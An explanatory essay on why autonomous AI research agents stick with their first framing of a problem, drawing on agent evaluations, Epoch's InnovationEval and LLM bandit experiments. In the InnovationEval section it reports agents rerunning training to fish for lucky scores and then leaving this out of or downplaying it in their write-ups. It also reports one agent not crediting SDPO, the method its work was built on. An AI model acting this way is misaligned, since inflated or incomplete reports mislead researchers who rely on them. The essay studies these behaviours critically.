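# Why autonomous research agents fail to abandon their initial framing

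## What a framing is and what it means to abandon one

An autonomous research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can plan a study, run experiments and write up the results without a person directing each step. These agents now take projects from a question to a finished paper. Researchers who read the records of these projects repeatedly find that the agent settles early on one way of seeing the problem and keeps using it even after getting results that count against it.

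Research agents frequently fix bugs, swap datasets and drop ideas, but they seem to revisit the assumptions that produced those ideas much less often. This section defines terms for telling these changes apart, starting with how an agent works.

### The research loop

An agent has two parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold (many engineers call it the harness) is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and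 queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message.

A model's context is everything it can see when it chooses its next step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, word for word, so a plan from the first hour is still there in the fifth, as long as it all fits. When a long run nears the size limit, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in the coding tool Claude Code keeps design decisions, open bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool outputs. An agent can also hand a narrower task to a subagent, which is another run of a model that starts with a clean context. The subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or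 two thousand.

In the research loop, an agent receives a question, makes a plan, runs an experiment, reads the result and updates the plan, until it stops and writes the paper. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight pairings of model and scaffold on 100 tasks, most of them open-ended questions drawn from published science. They divide the work into planning, literature search, execution, analysis, writing and a final review in which the agent checks its own report. The average run took 92 steps.

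*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) represents the research loop with three terms: the agent's current set of hypotheses Hₜ, its next search or experiment qₜ, and the resulting evidence eₜ. The agent chooses qₜ based on Hₜ, receives eₜ, and revises Hₜ into Hₜ₊₁. A programmer often learns within seconds that a test has failed, but feedback in research is sparse and slow because the evidence for or against a claim builds up over many steps. The loop as written has no step for asking where the hypotheses in Hₜ came from.

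### Tactic, hypothesis and framing

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need intensive care. The model may become less accurate when new patients start to differ from the ones it learned from, and the hospital may not notice because the true outcomes reach its database months late. The hospital gives an agent 120 hours to find a way to detect the decline sooner. In the first hour, the agent writes a plan to look inside the prediction model for a signal that changes when accuracy falls and to build an alarm based on that signal.

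The agent begins with the activations in the last layer, the numbers that the model computes just before its answer, and trains a small classifier on them to tell good weeks from bad ones. The classifier learns poorly, so the agent lowers the learning rate, which sets how large a step each round of training takes. This is a change of tactic, because the agent keeps its hypothesis that last-layer activations reveal the drop. Then it finds that the signal also fires on harmless changes, such as an influx of younger patients, for whom the model's predictions are accurate. The agent switches to the model's confidence scores, which is a change of hypothesis.

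Both changes keep the assumption that the alarm has to come from inside the model, which the agent added and the hospital never asked for. This assumption is part of the framing, the set of assumptions that fix what the question is, which kinds of answer count and what evidence would settle it. Suppose the agent now asks whether a nurse could look up fifty recent patients each week, so that the hospital measures accuracy directly. The agent can then consider how many patients to check, which ones and how often, and no search through internal signals would have reached these options. Reframing means replacing the framing so that new options like these appear, whereas local revision changes a setting, a test or a claim within the same framing. In the notation above, the framing determines which hypotheses can enter Hₜ, so local revision can only move among hypotheses the current framing allows.

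Psychologists made this distinction long before research agents existed. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, taught 20 undergraduates to program a toy robot tank and then asked them to work out what an unexplained "repeat" key did. The key took a number N, and 17 of them started by assuming that N counts repetitions. Within that frame they could vary the details, such as whether the tank repeats the whole program N times or only the last instruction. But the key repeats the last N instructions once, so N selects what to repeat, and no change to the details within the counting frame gives the right rule.

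Nineteen of the 20 eventually found it, and how some of them did so shows what evidence against a framing looks like. They had seen the tank sometimes repeat a single step and sometimes repeat the whole program. Every counting hypothesis requires a fixed unit of repetition, so the results together ruled out the whole family of counting hypotheses, although each result alone had counted against only one of them.

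The division into three levels is a convenience, and others are possible. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* describes people as searching over hypotheses, experiments, ways of representing the data and experimental paradigms. A new way of representing the data could be either a local revision or a reframing. In practice, it counts as a reframing if it allows options that the old assumptions ruled out.

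### When a change at one level looks like a change at another

In the hospital example, the agent has tried five internal signals and all five have failed. It now claims that no internal signal can reveal a drop in accuracy, and sets out to write a paper on the impossibility. The agent has reversed its claim but kept the same framing, because its question is still about internal signals and the hospital still has no way of detecting a drop. A proof of impossibility would be a real contribution, but five failed attempts don't amount to one.

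A change of framing can also be mistaken for a change of tactic. Suppose the agent replaces the shifted data it generated itself with records from a second hospital. This looks like a tactic because only one file path changes in the log. But if the replacement makes the agent drop its old criterion for success, the framing has changed.

Goal drift can also be mistaken for reframing. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and drifts, through steps that each seem reasonable, into benchmarks for prompt engineering. The agent changes its question without having found anything wrong with the original one. Reframing keeps the user's goal and replaces the agent's assumptions about how to reach it. If the hospital had insisted on an alarm based on the model's internals, the agent should have reported the difficulty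 to the hospital.

In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, a battery study, the agent made local revisions instead of starting over. It had found the published paper behind its task and noted that the paper's method, which diagnoses ageing by fitting voltage curves, worked. It then chose its own question, how three ageing mechanisms depend on operating conditions, and built a physics simulation to answer it. The simulation was supposed to show one mechanism giving way to another, but loss of lithium dominated throughout. The agent reinterpreted this as a set of smaller transitions within lithium loss and kept going. When it reviewed its work, it found a problem with a secondary ratio but never asked whether the study was answering the right question.

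Fei and colleagues call this frame-lock and distinguish it from "local optimization", their label for endless tuning of minor settings. The case is persuasive, partly because the better path was available to the agent. Still, making such a judgement is harder than spotting a fabricated number, and Fei and colleagues treat their labels in this family as less certain than the rest.

Part of the trouble is that a failed experiment does not show which level the fault is on. A weak alarm might mean a bad learning rate, unsuitable test data, the wrong signal, or a wrong idea of what the alarm should be built from. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes existing agents as reducing the failure logs to a single guess about the cause, which keeps them in local trial and error. It distinguishes causes that call for refining the method, redesigning the test protocol, or switching hypothesis.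 Even switching hypothesis, the most drastic of these repairs, can leave the framing unchanged.

### Why keeping a framing is often right

Persistence is not a fault in itself, since a researcher who restarted at every anomaly would finish nothing. *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 2000) quotes Francis Crick's recollection that, during the search for the structure of DNA, James Watson held that no good model ever accounted for all the facts, because some of the data was bound to be misleading or wrong. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a study of how US Army officers make sense of surprising reports, lists preserving a frame among the normal responses to data that doesn't fit, along with elaborating the frame, questioning it, comparing it with others, seeking a frame, and reframing.

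Some made-up numbers show how little an early failure should count. Suppose the hospital's agent gives its framing a 50% chance of being sound. A quick first test fails 80% of the time under a sound framing, because of bugs, thin data or bad settings, and 95% of the time under an unsound one. One failure lowers the chance that the framing is sound to 46%, which is too small a drop to justify starting over. Six such failures, if they are independent, lower it to 26%. A single failure on a careful test, which a sound framing would fail only 30% of the time and an unsound one still 95%, lowers it from 50% to 24%.

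Restarting also means losing much of the work the agent has put into reading the literature for its current approach and debugging the code. An agent at 26% with 100 hours left should probably switch to another approach if it can think of one with better prospects, but with five hours left it should probably finish what it has and report the weakness.

An agent fails to abandon a framing when it keeps that framing even though its own evidence and remaining budget favour a restart. The evidence must be the agent's own so that the agent is not judged in hindsight. An agent that missed the answer because nothing it saw pointed there was unlucky, or perhaps unimaginative, but it has not failed in this sense. Neither has an agent that had too little time left to restart.

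This definition makes the failure awkward to measure, because whether a restart was worthwhile depends on what else the agent could have tried, and an agent stuck in a framing may never write down an alternative. Fei and colleagues run into this problem. An outside check can catch an agent that finds a flaw and ignores it by comparing the review with the report, but if the agent never considers a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare against. Someone who knows the field has to supply the missing option, and people may disagree about whether the agent could have thought of it.

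### Committing too soon and rejecting too soon

Premature commitment means settling on one approach before the evidence justifies it. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traces failed runs of web-research agents to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, about 78% of failures became unrecoverable at the choice of search direction. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, the figure was around 6%. The harm done by a bad early choice therefore depends heavily on the task. A search direction is also closer to a hypothesis than to a framing, so the 78% should not be read as a rate of framing failures.

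Premature rejection means dropping a hypothesis after a test too weak to count against it. An agent can easily do this while also failing to abandon its framing. For example, the hospital's agent might try six internal signals in one afternoon, each on the same 200 simulated patients, and discard all six. One of the six may have been good and needed more data. Any faults in the shared data also affect all six tests, so together they are much weaker evidence against the framing than six independent failures would be. The agent has rejected its hypotheses too readily and has not questioned the framing at all, though from outside it looks open-minded.

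Something close to this happened in one of the two projects that human experts graded for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach in the remaining 110 hours.

Rejecting an idea quickly can even entrench a framing. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent searching for new neural network designs. In the first phase, most of its hypotheses were configuration tweaks with no new mechanism behind them. After its first bold idea failed, the agent became cautious, and its caution reinforced itself. The paper concludes that the loop would not have escaped this pattern without outside prompting. That is a judgement about what would have happened to a single agent, but the mechanism is plausible. When a bold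 idea fails once, perhaps for a trivial reason, every later bold idea can seem not worth trying.

More work is not enough by itself to make people abandon a framing. Schunn and Klahr gave 22 undergraduates a harder version of the mystery-key task, and half found the rule. Those who gave up had run slightly more experiments and spent longer than those who succeeded. The number of experiments run or hypotheses discarded is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's framing has changed, at least if agents resemble people in this respect. A better check is to read the trace, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, and look for options that the opening plan did not allow for.

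## What agents did when given a whole research question

Most tests of research agents give the agent a number to improve, such as a model's accuracy or the speed of a training run, and a program checks the result. The test's designer has already decided what the question is and what counts as an answer, so the agent has little room to pick a bad framing. Kirgis and colleagues left those decisions to the agent. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent a large budget and the central question of a research paper that had not yet been published, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

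Some developers have instead tested open-ended research by sending AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. But conference review is noisy. In both 2014 and 2021, two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. People who have spent months on a question are harder to impress with a plausible draft, and the agent can't look up findings that aren't online yet.

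### Two questions and a budget

The first question, from a group including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. The group asked whether researchers can decompose, measure and control personas as positions in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The better-known alternative, activation steering, adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. The agent had to produce a method for shifting behaviour, evidence on whether the shifts were independent, and at least one test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

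The second question, from a group including Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN reads labelled rows together with new ones and predicts the new rows' labels in a single pass, with no further training. It loses accuracy without warning when the new rows stop resembling the labelled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that uses only unlabelled new data and goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes without reducing accuracy.

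The hospital example in the previous section is loosely similar, but the hospital didn't specify where the alarm should come from. The TabPFN question required a contribution that depends on what is special about this kind of model, and its background notes warned that a detector ignoring those features would be "leaving signal on the table". Part of the agent's framing therefore came from the question itself.

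In both main runs, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24, and $3,000 in credit for the model's own reasoning. It also had credit for renting GPUs (the processors that run AI experiments), its own computer and access to the open web. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and hand work to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

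Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit to an approach too quickly in two pilot runs, so they barred each agent from starting to write its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough. The exception mattered because neither agent explored for as long as it had planned.

### The personas run

The personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for it. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without ever coming back to the other two. This is premature commitment, caused here by an early success.

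The agent set out to show that a trait trained into a model would carry over to behaviours outside the training. An early test showed no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim within the first ten hours. It then used much more computing power to confirm the negative result than the original test had used. It replicated the finding on models from two families, testing one family at sizes from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

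David Africa, one of the authors who graded the paper, suspected that the data was the problem. The agent had used only a few training texts, which it had written itself or generated with a model. The kind of harmful behaviour it was looking for is hard to bring out even with good data. If Africa is right, the agent dropped its most interesting hypothesis after a test that was unlikely to support it even if it was true, and its replication had the same weakness.

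The first blind reviewer gave the draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the follow-up experiments the reviewer asked for. One compared the agent's method with a rival steering method that had the same training budget, and the rival did well enough to overturn the paper's main claim. Running these experiments was good scientific practice, but it left the agent with little to report. In its own final review, the agent found no positive claim about controlling personas and "only a measurement claim".

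Even the measurements were doubtful. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then scored them mainly by counting words typical of that trait. Africa called this potentially circular. The five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) also looked hand-picked. Africa gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality but 2 out of 6 overall, a reject.

The agent reported that it was finished while its own grade was still below "Weak Accept". When the team gave it another day, it ran one last experiment, a nine-hour test of a new method on three high-end GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent stopped after using just over a third of its token budget. The agent could still come up with a new method late in the run, but it did so only after it had declared the paper complete and the team had given it more time.

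### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent, mentioned in the previous section, generated more options and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. These included signals based on the model's attention to its labelled rows and on gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes. The agent then settled on a paper reporting a negative result, 40 hours earlier than it had scheduled.

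The technical work that followed was competent. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing until the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When an experiment on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". It finished with three and a half hours left, received the extension, and submitted its final draft with 59% of its API budget unspent.

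The resulting paper made two negative claims. The first was that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on inputs if the inputs look the same as before. This is true almost by definition, since an unlabelled batch contains only inputs. The second was that when the inputs do change, signals from inside TabPFN offer no advantage over methods that ignore its internals. The agent's only evidence for the second claim was that the signals it tried had failed, and Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

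The paper also offered a simple alarm based on the model's outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones. As far as Nguyen could tell, it was either an existing published method or part of another. Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject, with the highest possible confidence.

Nguyen, drawing on experience in the field, agreed in the review that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent's rejections in this run were therefore probably correct, even though Kirgis and colleagues seem right about the method when they describe both agents as rejecting reasonable hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and weak tests. The agent went wrong at the next step, when it generalized from a handful of failures and stopped looking for other kinds of signal.

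Kirgis and colleagues say that the agent "reframed the goal" when it turned from building a detector to arguing that none could exist. But as in the hospital example, this reversed a claim and kept the framing. The agent had most of its time and money left, so it was well placed to start again. The human researchers had also found something they considered worth submitting, so the question was probably not a dead end.

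### What the agents did with criticism

Both agents could have learned from their AI reviewers that something was badly wrong. The referee subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the same faults that the human experts did. In its final review of the TabPFN paper, it objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is nearly the same as Nguyen's complaint. In its review of the personas paper, it called the chosen traits "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case".

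The failure is easier to establish here than in the battery study from the previous section, because the agents had written the decisive objection in their own working files. In the battery study, the agent never raised that kind of objection itself. The agents here responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications until they could describe the paper as honest. Africa, watching the personas run, remarked that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

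The way the reviews presented their criticism may be part of the reason. They listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, was also much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

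The referee was also too lenient, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An author who gets a weak reject can reasonably think the paper needs one more round of polishing, so local revision was a sensible response at first, but much less so the tenth time, when the verdict still hadn't changed. It's unclear how well the AI reviewers could judge papers. They saw only bad papers from these agents, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed to judge them just as well.

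The scaffold let the agents start over by launching a subagent with no knowledge of the failed approaches. They rarely did this, though they used subagents all the time for other jobs.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid or misrepresented results. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them as the evidence came in. Some of the collaborators still thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what it is meant to measure. The team reserved the term for papers that get a high score by deceiving a reviewer. But the collaborators had a point, because an agent can always finish a paper that reports a thorough negative result, whatever its experiments show.

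### The same question with a different model

OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions, which may have held the agents back. The team's workaround restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its project files, and the agent lost some of its context each time. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. The team argues that the restarts made little difference, since the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts.

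As a check, they gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own Codex scaffold. If the agent stopped with time and money left, an outer loop prompted it to continue and gave it a new review from another copy of the model. This agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. Its draft had misformatted figures and no appendices. It did find and use a dataset with a real shift, which the Opus agent did only in its last few experiments.

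Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all of the failures. The outcome was similar, but the Sol agent reached it differently. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to the next and started scaling up a candidate only when little money remained. Given the expense, it arguably explored for too long, whereas the Opus agents had stopped exploring too early, so a rule forcing agents to explore for longer would not have helped it.

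### Disagreement about the cause

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what caused the failures and accept that the evidence does not settle it. The core team attributes them to a lack of creativity and judgment. Some coauthors prefer other explanations, including faulty reasoning, myopia, functional fixedness (a term from the psychology of problem solving) and "epistemic lock-in", roughly an inability to revise a view once formed.

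The two main runs may have failed for different reasons. The personas agent had three methods on its list and dropped two of them untested, so it can't have been short of ideas. It seems more likely that it misjudged when to stop looking. The TabPFN agent had worked through its list and found nothing to replace it with, which fits either a lack of creativity or lock-in. Researchers could tell these two apart by giving the question and the data to a new agent that has never seen the failed plan. If the new agent finds other options, the old context was the obstacle. If it gets stuck in the same place, the model probably lacks the ideas.

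The behaviour may be partly due to agents losing track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, just as they ignored the limits on page length. Kirgis and colleagues link this to compaction. An agent that has forgotten its instruction to keep exploring will look like one that won't reconsider its framing.

The study's design also pushed the agents towards this behaviour. They had to deliver a paper even if all they had was a negative result, whereas a human researcher with six failed ideas can put the project aside. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, with far more computing power for training, and no human attempted either question within the agents' limits. It is hard to guess how many good researchers would have started again on the second day with a deadline on the sixth.

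The evidence comes from five runs on two questions. Two of the runs were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off, and the team thought their papers were too weak to send out for grading. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. That could have made them harsher, but the faults they describe are specific enough for other experts to check. The team withheld the detailed logs of the TabPFN run while the human paper was unpublished, so outsiders had to wait to check that run.

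Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Before the experiments, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, and seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment as the most likely reason for a failure. Many collaborators therefore held the favoured explanation before anyone had read a trace, which is a reason to treat it with a little caution. However, the results contradicted another of their predictions. Nine of eleven had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but the agents completed all of the research engineering, and the team stepped in only for the OpenClaw bug.

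### When the goal is a number

ResearchGym, an earlier benchmark covered in Kirgis and colleagues' survey of related work, is a tighter test based on five recent AI papers. It fixes the measure of success and leaves only the method open. Agents get the data, baselines and test code but not the original method, and must develop their own. Code scores the full attempt and 39 smaller tasks. Agents don't have to decide what counts as an answer, so much of the framing is already set.

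The research group Epoch AI applied the same idea to one large problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results from its test, InnovationEval. The agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its main training on text. Their work was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to beat, but no internet access.

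Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training down, and when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though it may have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their own runs for that reason.

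When the agents stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose, for example, that a useless method scores 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point from chance alone. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, so the method appears to have gained 1.5 points. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

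The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest than this, and the type of task may explain some of the difference. An agent whose paper is failing can scale back its claims if it has no score to raise, while an agent whose method is failing to reach a numerical target can keep trying for a lucky result. In both cases the agent stays busy and appears to make progress without rethinking its approach. The two studies used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

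Epoch then tried newer models that showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper, which was probably in their training data. These models did not need to invent SDPO themselves. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but abandoned it after several negative results. It submitted another method, and the change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to the score.

This is a clearer case of premature rejection than anything in the shadow evaluations, because the original experiments had already shown that the rejected method, SDPO, beats the baseline. A run of failures was therefore much more likely to come from a bug or a bad setting than from a fault in the method, and an agent that remembered the paper should have kept debugging. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO and got the highest score, though it still fell short of the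 original result. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work.

Owen and Bye take this as evidence that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. An agent that can't get good methods to work will also collect false evidence against a sound framing.

InnovationEval is a hard test. Epoch chose SDPO because it was a success, and most human teams that try to beat a strong baseline probably don't come up with anything as good. With only one target, luck can also have a large effect on the result. The agents didn't match a good human result, but that doesn't show that they do worse than a typical researcher with the same budget.

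### Fast improvement on other measures

Elsewhere, AI models are improving very quickly at research work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On coding and optimization, these models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

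An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports the trend more than the exact figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves are less certain because METR's estimates depend on how long the tasks take people, which varies a lot between individuals. A systematic error as large as that variation would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

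A model can finish 27-hour tasks and still close its exploration of a research question after five hours. The 27-hour tasks have checkable answers, so whoever wrote them has already done the framing. An agent can get much better at such tasks without getting any better at noticing that it has asked the wrong question. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their own work, where an older Opus model in the same scaffold built and shipped a phone app without help.

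METR's hard-to-score tasks come closer to the problem. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and what makes a good measurement. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving on this kind of work from a low starting point, but nobody has yet measured how fast the improvement carries over to choosing and abandoning a framing.

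The shadow evaluations are also becoming outdated. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than doubles between early July and late November 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since the runs. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

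## Settling too early on one of several known options

The personas agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied never tried two of the three methods on its own list, so it could have done better just by dividing its time differently. Mathematicians have studied this kind of choice, called the multi-armed bandit problem, since the 1930s. The problem is precisely defined and has good solutions, so researchers can measure how far a language model falls short of them. That is much harder to do with a whole research project.

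### Arms, regret and lock-in

The multi-armed bandit is named after slot machines, which people used to call one-armed bandits. It has K arms, and each arm a pays a random reward with a fixed average μ(a) that the agent doesn't know. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It can explore by pulling an arm to learn more about it, or exploit by pulling the arm that looks best so far.

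Regret is what the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average and aₜ is the arm the agent pulls in round t, then

R(T) = Σ [μ* − μ(aₜ)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Under the simplest rule, called greedy, the agent pulls each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, written Q(a).

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, another gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average can fall but never reach 0, because it includes that first reward. The agent therefore never pulls the better arm again, however long it runs, and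 never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

The 0.20 is a minimum because it leaves out runs in which neither arm gives a reward at first, which also have probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. In those runs, an agent that breaks ties at random keeps trying until one arm gives a reward, then stays with that arm permanently. The worse arm gives the first reward with probability 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45, which adds about 0.09 to the chance of locking onto it. In a run locked onto the worse arm, regret grows by 0.1 every round, to about 5 after 50 rounds and about 100 after 1,000.

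The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) prevents this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. After trying each arm once, it picks the arm with the largest value of

Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a)),

where N(a) is how often the agent has pulled arm a and c sets how strongly it explores. The bonus shrinks for an arm that the agent keeps pulling and slowly grows for one that it neglects. After the unlucky start above, with c = 1, the better arm scores √(ln t), which keeps rising. UCB goes back to it by round 11 at the latest, even if the worse arm has paid every single time.

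Thompson sampling uses randomness instead. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the agent draws a random number for each arm from the distribution

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for an arm with few pulls, so a neglected arm sometimes wins. After the same unlucky start, the agent pulls the better arm in the next round with probability 1/6. Under UCB and Thompson sampling, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of T, while under the greedy rule it grows in proportion to T.

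Exploring helps only if the agent has enough rounds left to use what it learns. In the last round, an agent maximizing reward should pull the arm that looks best.

### How language models choose between arms

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. In the main experiment, the model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. The best button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompt included the history of the model's presses.

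A suffix failure is a run in which the model never picks the best arm again after a certain round. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never picked the best arm in the second half of the game in five runs out of ten. The greedy rule did the same in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%. In a longer experiment of 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's 20 runs chose the best arm only a few times. Some other prompts led to the opposite fault, in which the model kept picking all the arms about equally often and never used what it had learned. GPT-5.6 Sol's run on the TabPFN question, which spent most of its money moving between hypotheses, looks more like this second fault.

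Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the raw history with a summary of how often each arm had been tried and its average reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider the summary very important, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 had suffix failures in 12% of 40 longer runs with the raw history and 3% with the summary, a difference of about four runs. If the summary is that important, this matters for research agents, whose context is much closer to a raw log. It's also hard to see how to summarize results usefully when an agent has tried each idea only once.

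*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li et al., 2026) uses the same probabilities as the example above. A model had to delegate simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one that answered correctly with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.5. The prompt included each peer's record and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds.

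In most runs, the model sent nearly all its questions to one peer, often the worse one, so the distribution of choices across runs had two peaks. UCB's distribution had a single peak, on the side of the better peer. The models split in the same way when the peers were equally good, so small early differences seem to have decided the outcome. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer for nearly the whole run.

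The gap between these peers is small, so choosing the wrong one is partly bad luck. Even an agent that divided the 50 questions evenly would find the worse peer ahead about 20% of the time. The lopsided counts are better evidence of a problem than the wrong choices, because a model that sends 48 questions to one peer has hardly tested the other.

A similar problem comes up in a larger experiment in the same paper, where GPT-5 worked on hard science questions alongside three smaller models and chose whose answer to read. It picked Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. Choi and colleagues describe this as settling on what appears to be an arbitrary early favourite, but by their own figures Qwen was the most accurate of the three smaller models before the discussion started. GPT-5 had chosen well, although it had done very little to check whether it had.

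### Whether more randomness helps

An obvious remedy is to raise the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested temperatures from 0 to 2 on DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, with 200 games of 100 rounds for each setting.

In one version of the task, both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25. At temperature 0, the models chose the same arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They almost always began with the first arm in the prompt, and an early win was often enough to keep them there. Staying with one arm doesn't lower the expected reward when the arms are equal, so it's a sign of a habit more than a mistake. People given the same task split their choices about evenly.

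In the other version, the arms gave a reward with probability 0.75 and 0.25. The models quickly found the better arm and did well, but they rarely tried the other one again. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched far more often and its reward fell from about 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, too few to explain much of it. Gemini also chose the worse arm about a third of the time.

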